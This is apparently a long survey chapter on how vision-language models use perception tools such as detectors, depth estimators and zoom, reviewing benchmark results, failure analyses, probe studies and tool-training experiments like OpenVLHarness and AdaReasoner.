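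A text-only model could use the boxes, the text and the programs, but not the outlines, crops or coloured maps.

### Measuring a distance across three photographs

One question from SparBench, a spatial benchmark, comes with three photographs of an office corner. A red point marks a window in the first and a blue point marks a cabinet in the third. The question is how far apart the centres of the two objects are, and the correct answer is 1.1 metres. Without tools, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1.7. With OpenVLHarness, it took these steps:

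1. The camera tool estimated how the camera had moved and turned between the photographs.
2. The depth estimator produced a depth map for each photograph.
3. The detector found one window in the first photograph and five cabinets in the third.
4. The coding agent wrote a program to calculate the distance, but it crashed after looking for row 182,417 in a depth map with 966 rows.
5. The VLM read the error message and asked for a program that stayed inside the map. The new program returned 1.1957 metres, which became the answer.

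The program places a pixel $(u, v)$ with depth $Z$ at the 3D point

$$P = \left(\frac{(u - c_x)Z}{f_x},\ \frac{(v - c_y)Z}{f_y},\ Z\right),$$

where $c_x$, $c_y$, $f_x$ and $f_y$ describe the camera's lens and image centre. It then uses the camera positions to move both points into the same coordinates and measures the distance between them.

SparBench gives partial credit for numerical answers by checking whether the relative error is below each of ten limits, from 50% down to 5%. The answer 1.1957 is 8.7% too high, so it falls within nine of the limits and scores 0.9. The answer without tools is 55% too high and scores zero.

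But the measurement was wrong, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and the answer was close partly by coincidence. The program used the first cabinet on the list, which hangs at the top of the photograph, instead of the lower one with the blue point. It also treated the coordinates of each box's right and bottom edges as the box's width and height. This hardly affected the window, because its box starts at the corner of the photograph, but it put the calculated centre of the cabinet about 11 pixels outside the cabinet's box.

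On a similar question, a GPT-6 model used the marked pixel itself. The depth there was 2.16 metres from the third camera, but the question asked for the distance from the first. The program converted the point to the first camera's position and got the correct answer, 2.40 metres.

Seeing each result can also help a model catch a mistake. When GPT-6 Sol had to count the pills in a photograph, the detector found 134 for "pill" and 72 for "round pill", with many pills in both sets. A program for merging the two sets reported a total of zero, which a ViperGPT program would have returned as the answer. GPT-6 Sol requested another program and got 139, the correct count.

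### Perception gains and search gains

Zhou and colleagues tested eight VLMs on 22 benchmarks. OpenVLHarness raised the models' average scores by 9.7 to 12.6 points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, improved on every benchmark. The Qwen3-VL scores are averages of three runs, while the GPT-6 scores come from single runs.

| Group of benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra alone | With OpenVLHarness | Qwen3-VL-8B alone | With OpenVLHarness |
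|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and detection (5) | 40.5 | 51.9 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| Web research about images (6) | 47.6 | 62.6 | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| General questions and hallucination (6) | 76.9 | 84.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Spatial reasoning (5) | 75.2 | 80.4 | 44.4 | 50.8 |
| All 22 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 34.2 | 45.4 |

The web research benchmarks are weak evidence about perception modules, because the VLMs had no web access when they were tested alone. Leaving out these six benchmarks reduces GPT-6 Astra's average gain from 9.9 to 8.0 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 11.2 to 8.8.

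Search probably also helped with the general questions, since that group includes SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 15.7 points on SimpleVQA but lost 0.9 on average over the other five benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra gained 6.2 points on those five, so the stronger model evidently made better use of the tools.

Among the perception tools, the camera tool had the clearest benefit. Accuracy rose by 8 to 17 points on questions where a VLM used it, and by at most about 4 points on questions where the VLM did not. Accuracy rose no more on questions with depth calls than on questions without them. The depth maps may still have helped, because the VLMs may have called the depth estimator mainly on hard questions.

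Over 23,700 questions, OpenVLHarness's tools corrected 2,336 of GPT-6 Astra's answers but also turned 700 correct answers into wrong ones. Over 24,410 questions, they corrected 4,649 of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and made 1,967 correct ones wrong.

### Counting objects and drawing boxes around them

A detector helps GPT-6 Astra much more with locating objects than with counting them. On CountQA, which asks how many objects there are in cluttered everyday photographs, the model scored 82.0 alone and 86.4 with OpenVLHarness. On FSCD-LVIS, which asks for a box around every object of a given kind in photographs with at least 21 of them, OpenVLHarness raised its score from 10.6 to 36.0.

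These two benchmarks use different photographs. FSC-147 and FSCD-147 allow a closer comparison because they use the same photographs, the first for counting and the second for drawing boxes. GPT-6 Astra's counting score rose from 44.0 to 46.1, and its box score roughly doubled, from 15.5 to 30.3.

Box scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold, and the final score averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. As on RefCOCO, overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 20 by 20 pixel box is 5 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, the overlap is $225/575 \approx 0.39$, which fails even the lowest threshold. A model can place every box roughly in the right position and still score close to zero. Most visual questions don't need such precise boxes, but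 a program that measures distances or sizes might.

Smaller models still need help with counting. On FSC-147 photographs containing 21 to 50 objects, Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly 5.0% of the time alone and 32.9% of the time with OpenVLHarness. With more than 100 objects, it was correct only 6.5% of the time, even with the detector.

### Harnesses that lowered scores

Zhou and colleagues also ran three other harnesses with the same VLMs: Visual Sketchpad, *OctoTools* (2025) and Codex. In OctoTools, a planner chooses among tools with standard descriptions, called tool cards, and an executor runs them. Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model that wrote ViperGPT's programs. The table gives averages over all 22 benchmarks, with GPT-6 Luna at medium reasoning effort.

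| Harness | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 38.3 | 45.8 |
| OctoTools | 31.8 | 36.8 | Not tested |
| Visual Sketchpad | 30.5 | 35.9 | 45.5 |
| Codex | 31.4 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| OpenVLHarness | 45.4 | 50.9 | 56.5 |

The OctoTools and Codex results show little about the value of vision tools. The researchers gave OctoTools only its base tool, which sends the question to the same VLM. In Codex, GPT-6 Luna ran code on 0.4% of the questions, and the Qwen models could evaluate only simple expressions. The scores are therefore lower mostly because the VLM was put inside a longer procedure that it hardly uses.

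Visual Sketchpad is a better comparison because it has a detector, a segmentation model, a depth estimator and zoom. None of the three harnesses could search the web, so the fairest comparison leaves out the web research benchmarks. On the other 16, Visual Sketchpad lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average by 4.6 points and raised GPT-6 Luna's by 0.8. OpenVLHarness raised them by 8.8 and 10.2 points. OpenVLHarness's detector and depth estimator are newer, which may account for part of the difference.

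### More reasoning in place of tools

OpenVLHarness calls the VLM several times per question, so extra computation could explain its advantage. Zhou and colleagues checked this by varying GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort. The costs below include the model's tokens but not the tools or the search services.

| GPT-6 Luna | Effort | Average score | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Medium | 45.8 | $0.58 |
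| Alone | Maximum | 48.0 | $3.17 |
| With OpenVLHarness | Low | 49.9 | $0.64 |
| With OpenVLHarness | Medium | 56.5 | $0.92 |
| With OpenVLHarness | Maximum | 60.1 | $2.99 |

GPT-6 Luna with tools at medium effort scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-6 Luna alone at maximum effort, at less than a third of the token cost. The lead is about the same without the web research benchmarks, so web access doesn't explain it.

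Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum without tools added 3.8 points on spatial reasoning but only 1.9 on counting and detection. Longer reasoning evidently does little to help a model find objects it has missed or draw more accurate boxes. A model also needs to do some reasoning to benefit from tools. At low effort, OpenVLHarness scored 2 points below GPT-6 Luna alone on spatial reasoning.

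### Adding the parts one at a time

An ablation with the two Qwen3-VL models adds one part of OpenVLHarness at a time. It uses at most 500 questions per benchmark, so its averages differ from those above.

| Version | 8B, general questions | 8B, overall | 32B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.0 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Tools with raw output | 52.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 |
| Readable output and full tool descriptions | 56.1 | 44.2 | 48.8 |
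| Memory for data and links, with images described in text | 57.5 | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Memory that also keeps the images | 59.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 |

With raw output, which had a short placeholder for each picture, the 8B model's score on general questions fell by 5.6 points, but its counting and detection score rose from 27.5 to 41.7. This is plausibly because a list of boxes already answers a detection question, while the model must work out what the data mean to answer a general question. The 32B model lost less than a point on general questions.

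The next version made the output readable and restored the full descriptions of when and how to use each tool. The 3.4-point gain for the 8B model could come from either change, so the Perception Programs experiments are better evidence on output format.

Replacing the tools' images with text descriptions of up to 160 tokens limited what memory could add. With these descriptions, the 8B model gained 0.7 points from memory, little more than the variation between runs. Keeping the images helped most with web research, where the 8B model gained a further 6.2 points. With the images, a model can crop an object from a photograph and pass the crop to an image search.

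### What went wrong in 9,893 failures

Zhou and colleagues used Kimi K3, an open-weight VLM, to classify the causes of 9,893 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B when it used OpenVLHarness. For each failure, Kimi K3 received the question, the correct answer, the images and the record of tool calls, and chose one main cause. The figures are rounded averages over the benchmarks in each group.

| Main cause | Counting and detection | Web research | General questions | Spatial reasoning |
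|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't call a tool it needed | 9% | 49% | 37% | 49% |
| A tool returned wrong output | 75% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| Correct output was unusable or ignored | 3% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty reasoning | 5% | 24% | 39% | 40% |
| A problem with the question or its reference answer | 8% | 8% | 5% | 0% |

Most counting and detection errors came from crowded images with more than 25 objects, where the detector missed some objects or merged several into one. The VLM's choice of queries may also have contributed to some of these errors. In the pill example, the detector missed five pills with the query "pill" but found them with "round pill", so a better query can sometimes make up for a detector's mistakes.

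Human annotators agreed with Kimi K3's labels on 92% of 100 sampled failures. This agreement is high enough to trust the large differences in the table, but not the exact sizes of the small categories. If about 8% of the labels are wrong, the true share of unusable or ignored output could be well above or below 3 to 8%. The audit also misses correct answers reached through faulty steps, like the distance in the office corner.

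A stronger model would probably fail differently. GPT-6 Astra answered 2.6% of all questions without calling a tool, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so omitted calls are probably less common among its failures. Crowded images probably still cause errors, because GPT-6 Astra uses the same detector.

Which repairs work also depends on the cause of the failures. Kimi K3 judged 87% of the coding agent's calls in the SparBench failures to be incorrect. Zhou and colleagues had another AI agent write reusable tools for 3D measurements, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's SparBench score by 8.2 points, while rewriting the instructions lowered it by 0.5. On ERQA, another spatial benchmark, the model had often failed to call the tools it had, and rewriting the instructions added 4.1 points while new tools added only 0.2.

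### Errors with medical images

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, found that tools could do much more harm to an untrained model. They gave InternVL3-8B access to 15 tools, including models that outline organs and lesions, and its average score on six medical benchmarks fell from 54.7% to 38.9%. They then examined 100 errors per benchmark by hand, allowing more than one cause per error:

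| Type of error | InternVL3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Wrong argument name | 16.1% | 0% |
| Invalid argument format | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Wrong argument content, such as an irrelevant region | 56.7% | 22.1% |
| Problem with the format of the tool's output | 15.5% | 31.9% |
| Faulty reasoning after using a tool | 73.8% | 11.6% |

InternVL3-8B usually wrote valid calls, but it often queried the tools about the wrong thing and then reasoned badly from the results. GPT-5 made these mistakes much less often, and its most common problem was output format. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the audit of Qwen3-VL-8B, because omitted calls have no category here and one error can count several times.

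Training InternVL3-8B to use the tools removed most of these errors. In one remaining failure, the trained model had to name the fracture in an X-ray of a wrist. It used three tools, which correctly outlined the fracture, sharpened the image and located the break at the end of the radius, a bone in the forearm. The model then answered "Jones fracture", which is a break in the foot, instead of "Smith fracture".

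## Models that look for themselves: end-to-end perception and the zoom tool

The models in the OpenVLHarness tests have their own image encoders, so a detector or depth estimator gives them a second source of information about an image they have already processed. An end-to-end model has only its encoder's output. Whether that is a handicap depends on what the encoder passes to the language model and how well the language model uses it.

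### Where the two designs differ

An end-to-end model passes on much more of the image than a detector does. If each vector covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, the 800 by 600 photograph of the cats becomes about 600 vectors, with roughly 22 for each cat. A detector reduces each cat to a label, a score and four coordinates, which can't show whether the orange cat's eyes are closed. The vectors may well contain that information. Small objects get few vectors, though. A 14 by 14 pixel price tag fills a quarter of one square, and the vector for that square also has to represent the shelf around it.

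An end-to-end model can return to its image vectors at any time while it writes, but the vectors never change. If the number on a player's shirt is blurred in those vectors, the model can only guess it. A reasoner with a separate perceiver can send a query about the number, and the perceiver can process that part of the photograph at a higher resolution. This works only if the reasoner's input indicates that there is something to query.

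End-to-end models also handle uncertainty differently. Suppose four cats are half hidden behind a curtain, and a detector gives each a 0.4 chance of being a cat. With a cut-off of 0.5, a program finds no cats and answers "no" to "Is there a cat behind the curtain?" If the four chances are accurate and independent, the probability of at least one cat is $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. An end-to-end model has no cut-off between its encoder and its language model, so several weak signs can together lead it to answer "yes". A modular system can also preserve uncertainty by calculating with probabilities, as NS-CL did, but most of the systems described so far turn scores into yes-or-no decisions early.

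When an end-to-end model reads an 8 on a gas meter as a 3, training can pass the error back through the language model and adjust the encoder. In a system with a separate detector, the detector's score cut-off blocks this, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the list of boxes the same. RAPID avoided this problem for captions by comparing the rewards of several attempts. Developers of end-to-end models don't always train the encoder, though. Ma, Zhang and colleagues kept it frozen when they trained two VLMs to zoom.

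Separate modules are much easier to replace than the parts of an end-to-end model. A developer can swap one detector for a better one if both return boxes. Replacing the encoder in an end-to-end model means retraining the projection matrix $W$, and often the language model as well. If the old encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the new one's have 1,152, the old $W$ can't multiply the new vectors. Even if the lengths match, the numbers mean different things, so $W$ still has to be retrained.

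Finally, a person can check a detector's boxes against the photograph and see that the third black cat counted is on the rug. An end-to-end model can write that there are two black cats on the sofa, but it may have reached its answer some other way. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model's prediction.

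### End-to-end models also misread images

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% when it was given the questions without the images and videos.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction someone is facing. Another 41% came from faulty inferences about things not shown, such as a person's motive or an earlier event, and 5% came from reasoning. Reasoning errors were rare partly because the benchmark excludes questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge. The 53% for perception may be too low, because the inference category includes cases where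 the model missed a decisive visual cue, which was presumably visible. Those cases were the largest single cause, at 21%. The benchmark also leaves out questions that a sharp close-up would answer immediately, so the perception errors are not mainly about tiny details.

Misreading an image can also make a model fail a longer task. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 258 assistant tasks with photographs, documents and screenshots. In one, the model had to read numbers from pictures of products, work out how many to buy and fill a shopping cart. In some failures the model didn't complete the main steps, and in others it completed them with wrong information from an image.

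Planning failures, in which the model could not complete the steps, made up 51% of failures for Qwen 3.5-4B, the smallest model. At 27 billion parameters, planning accounted for 30% of failures and misread information for 51%. For Claude 4.5 Opus, planning accounted for 23% and misread information for 53%. In 29 of its 70 misreadings, Opus identified an object wrongly, and in 16 it made an error reading text.

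This doesn't mean that larger models are worse at perception. Qwen 3.5-4B failed about 228 of the tasks, while Opus failed 132. The classification also counts a misreading only if the model completed the rest of the task, so it leaves out misreadings by small models that get stuck early. This may explain part of the shift from planning errors to perception errors. Ma, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a cleaner test would compare tasks with and without visual inputs.

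### Information that the language model leaves unused

A model can misread an image because the encoder never captured a detail or because the language model failed to use it. To tell which happened, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors. If the probe can recover the detail, the vectors contained it.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with their own encoders on six visual tasks, including matching points between images. The VLMs often did no better than chance, although their encoders' vectors contained enough information to answer. Probes remained about as accurate at every layer of the VLM, so the model was not losing the information. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the vectors. The options the VLMs chose also resembled those they chose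 without the images.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests whether models can copy out the contents of a grid from a picture. The accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B collapsed quickly as the grids grew, while a probe on their encoders stayed accurate for much larger grids. The probe used vectors from before the step that compresses them for the language model, so some of the loss may happen in the compression. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) estimates that the needed evidence about an object and its colour, material or shape was in the VLM's vectors for 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's errors, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

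The encoders are less useful in practice than these figures suggest, because a probe is trained on correct answers to one narrow task, while the language model has to interpret the same vectors for any question. Encoders also miss some information. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of older models, found that they captured little about how objects were arranged. A depth estimator or detector can supply some of this missing information, which the language model can't recover by using the encoder's vectors better.

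*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when probes show enough detail in the vectors for both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. An end-to-end model can evidently lose details by reducing an image to words, which is also the main weakness of captions.

### When a caption works better than the image

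*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs do better if they put the image into words first. The pictures show everyday objects of eight kinds, each in one of four corners, and the model has to report or compare the objects' kinds or locations. Some tasks add distracting objects, and others put irrelevant images between the relevant ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from the images, from true captions, from captions it had written in separate conversations, or from both its own captions and the images.

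| Task | Images | Own captions | Own captions and images | True captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify or compare kinds of object | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Identify or compare locations | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Pick out an object by kind among distractors | 55.9% | 77.9% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Remember locations across other images | 42.2% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 89.6% |

With true captions, the model got nearly all the basic location questions right, so it could do the reasoning. Its own captions raised its score by almost 29 points, which shows that it could extract locations from the images but often failed to use them when it answered directly. Putting the images back alongside the captions removed much of the gain. Weng and colleagues suggest that the images interfere or use up the model's limited attention. Self-written captions produced similar improvements in GPT-4o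 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

Results from self-written and true captions are 26 points apart on the basic location questions, although the paper describes them as comparable. The model's captions must have contained many wrong or missing locations, so better use of what it sees would not fix all of its errors.

The tasks also suit captions unusually well. The model was instructed to report each object's kind and location, which were the only properties the questions covered. With eight kinds and four corners, a short sentence can include everything needed to answer them, which was not true of the more varied images in CaptionQA.

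### Long reasoning and the image

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that a long chain of reasoning helps a model only up to a point, even if the model does better once the facts are in writing. They interrupted three reasoning VLMs at different stages and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose during the early reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it later fell by more than 2% from its peak.

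When one of the models reasoned in full, 55% of its errors were perception errors and 33% were logic errors. Many of the perception errors disappeared when the model had to answer earlier. The test for this was lenient, because an error counted as recoverable if the model was right at any earlier stopping point, and some of those right answers could have been lucky.

Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". As a VLM writes, it gives each earlier piece of text or image a weight, called attention, that affects what it writes next. During long reasoning, attention to the image dropped to almost nothing. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern on four benchmarks, where attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) adds that reasoning shifts attention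 towards irrelevant parts of the image.

A model may pay less attention to the image because it no longer needs it, for example after correctly writing down the number on a sign. Showing the image again during the reasoning is a better test of whether forgetting it causes errors. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, this improved final accuracy by about 1.5%, so forgetting the image seems to be a real but fairly small problem, at least on those benchmarks.

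More recent results are mixed. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at high, extra high and maximum reasoning effort. It scored 64%, 50% and 56% respectively on questions about what had happened before a scene, and 44%, 49% and 56% on questions about whether an action was physically possible. The 522 questions were split among eleven categories, so changes of a few points mean little.

The loss can be greater when a model has to return to an image after much other work. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, success rates were nearly 20 points lower when all the images came in the first message than when they arrived during the conversation. By the time a model needed an early image, it might have made dozens of tool calls. A written note of what the image showed might help, if the model knew what to write down.

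### Zooming in

Crop-and-zoom falls between end-to-end perception and separate modules. The model gives the coordinates of a region, and software cuts that region out of the image and enlarges it. The model's own encoder then turns the crop into vectors. The tool returns pixels, so it has no fixed list of labels and no confidence cut-off. The crop also shows a person where the model looked, but not how it interpreted that region.

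Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, give an example of how the vectors change. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, and an object that fills a square of 3 by 3 vectors gets nine of them. If the enlarged crop also gets 256 vectors, the magnification along each side is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{256}{9}} \approx 5.3.$$

Zooming in is usually thought to help because VLMs often shrink large images before encoding them, leaving the model without the pixels it needs. To test this, Ge and colleagues collected 2,753 cases in which three VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters first answered wrongly, then answered correctly after zooming in on the right region. They excluded cases where zooming in on a random region also worked. When the first image had been shrunk, they checked whether something simpler than a new crop from the original would have been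 enough.

When the first image had about one-seventeenth of the original pixels, enlarging the relevant region of that same blurry image fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. Most of these errors therefore came from having too few vectors for the object rather than too little detail in the image. Questions about text required the original pixels more often than questions about objects did.

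Giving the language model the object's old vectors again, without encoding anything new, fixed only 4% to 19%. So even if a probe can extract a fact from the vectors, as in the probe studies, the language model may still fail to extract it when pointed to them.

Ge and colleagues gave the models the correct region, which is a big advantage. When the models had to find it themselves in the most heavily shrunken images, their boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) reports that a random crop barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about an object's attributes, raising its score from 70.4% to 71.4%, while a crop chosen by the paper's method raised it to 85.2%.

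A crop can also be too tight. On questions about relative position, the chosen crops scored 80.3%, but crops based on the correct boxes scored only 72.4% because they cut out the surroundings. In the cat photograph, a close-up of the cat on the rug would show its colour clearly but might not show that it is in front of the sofa.

Errors about depth are harder still to fix this way. Guo and colleagues ran four models in Claude Code and Codex, two harnesses that let a model manipulate and re-examine images. Total failures fell from 944 to 759. Failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and those from misjudged size or fit fell from 137 to 105. But the models mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects lined up in space almost as often as before, with failures of this kind falling only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no depth information, so a separate depth estimator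 can help more here than a zoom tool.

### Counting what the tool repairs and what it breaks

A model that gets more questions right after training with a zoom tool may have learned to zoom well, or it may simply have become better at answering. To separate the two, Ma, Zhang and colleagues count the answers that the tool fixes and breaks, as in the earlier comparison of visual programs with a VLM. They also split both counts by whether the model called the tool, so its overall effect on accuracy is

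$$G = R_{\text{call}} + R_{\text{no call}} - B_{\text{call}} - B_{\text{no call}}.$$

Here $R$ is the share of all questions that become right when the tool is available, and $B$ is the share that become wrong. An answer can change even if the model never calls the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can affect the response.

Suppose a model gets 53 of 100 questions right without the tool:

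| Answer without the tool | When the tool is available | Questions | Answers that change | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Model calls it | 30 | 12 become right | +12 |
| Wrong | Model doesn't call it | 17 | 1 becomes right | +1 |
| Right | Model calls it | 25 | 4 become wrong | −4 |
| Right | Model doesn't call it | 28 | 1 becomes wrong | −1 |

The effect is $12 + 1 - 4 - 1 = 8$, so the model gets 61 right with the tool. These two totals are close to the 53.0% and 61.2% that Qwen3-VL-8B scored before training, but the split between the rows is invented.

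Each row can change for several reasons. The 12 repaired answers, for example, are the product of how many answers were wrong, how often the model called the tool on those questions, and how often the call worked:

$$0.47 \times \frac{30}{47} \times \frac{12}{30} = 0.12.$$

If training raises the score without the tool to 68, only 32 wrong answers are left to correct. With the same calling and success rates, the tool corrects about 8 answers instead of 12, even though the model uses it just as well.

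Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct final answers. When the models were tested without the tool, their average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.0% to 68.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Versions trained without the tool scored almost the same on this test, 64.4% and 67.8%. Since the encoders were frozen, the models must have become better at using the vectors they already had, which fits the evidence that VLMs leave much of the information in those vectors unused.

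Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change over training for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These percentages measure the size of the changes, whether they helped or hurt. For Qwen3-VL, accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it, so the tool's advantage shrank.

Training mainly reduced the harm that the tool did. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.2% with the tool, 6.2 points lower than without it. Nearly all of that loss remained when the researchers described the tool to the model but blocked its calls, so the description alone seems to have disrupted the model. Training reduced errors caused by the description in Qwen2.5-VL, while in Qwen3-VL it mainly reduced how often zooming turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

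To see why the tool still corrected so few mistakes, the researchers looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong with the tool after training. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of those questions, it should have called it on 82. It did call the tool on the other 99 questions. It chose the wrong region in 52 of them, and in another 37 the crop showed the answer clearly enough for a person, but the model still answered incorrectly.

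A more specific training signal may teach zooming better. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trains a model to choose regions that improve its answer, instead of rewarding only the final result. This raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on six benchmarks from 52.25 to 64.29, while three other cropping methods reached 54.43 to 57.16. Because the baseline is the model before this training, the 12-point gain could include some of the tool-free improvement that Ma, Zhang and colleagues found. Separating that improvement from the benefit of zooming would require testing the trained model without crops.

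### AdaReasoner's larger gains

*AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) got much larger improvements by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a wider set of tools. One tool returns the coordinates of an object the model describes, and others read text, crop images, draw paths or insert one image into another. Another runs A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route around obstacles.

The largest gain was on VSP, where a model either plans a route past obstacles on a pictured map or checks a proposed route. Training on this task with tools raised the score from 28.1% to 97.6%. Training without tools raised it to only 46.6%, so the tools made a large difference. On jigsaw puzzles, training with tools raised the score from 45.7% to 96.6%, but training without them reached 86.4%.

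Song and colleagues also trained one model for several tasks and tested it with tool names and descriptions that it had not seen in training. V\* and HRBench, another test of small details, are the closest to the benchmarks in the zoom study:

| Model | VSP | Jigsaw | HRBench | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.1% | 45.7% | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with tools, no training | 30.5% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 55.0% |
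| AdaReasoner-7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 80.1% | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 with tools | 71.4% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 70.2% |

AdaReasoner gained about 50 points on VSP but only 5.5 on HRBench and 7.3 on V\*. The type of tool explains much of the difference. A\* calculates the best route on a map exactly once the model has the coordinates of the start, the goal and the obstacles. When the tool only crops a photograph, the model still has to do all the interpretation. Song and colleagues likewise attribute the smaller gains to open-ended tasks that no deterministic tool can solve.

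The training also differed. AdaReasoner first learned from worked examples of tool use, including some where a tool failed and the model had to continue without it. Its later rewards depended partly on well-formed tool calls. Ma, Zhang and colleagues' models had to learn to zoom well from the final answers alone. When the researchers tried a simple bonus for calling the tool, it mainly changed how often the models called it.

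The two studies also measure different things. Most of AdaReasoner's gains are measured against the original model, so they include any improvement in the model's own abilities as well as better tool use. The best evidence that a tool itself caused a gain comes from a test of A\*. A trained model scored 44.8% on route planning with the other tools but no A\*, and 96.3% when A\* was available during the reward-based training.

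Adding A\* only after training raised the route-planning score to 62.3%, so the model could make some use of a tool it had not been trained with. But on questions that only required checking a route, it called A\* unnecessarily, and its score fell from 94.2% to 80.0%. When A\* was available during training, the model learned to stop calling it on those questions and scored 99.2%.
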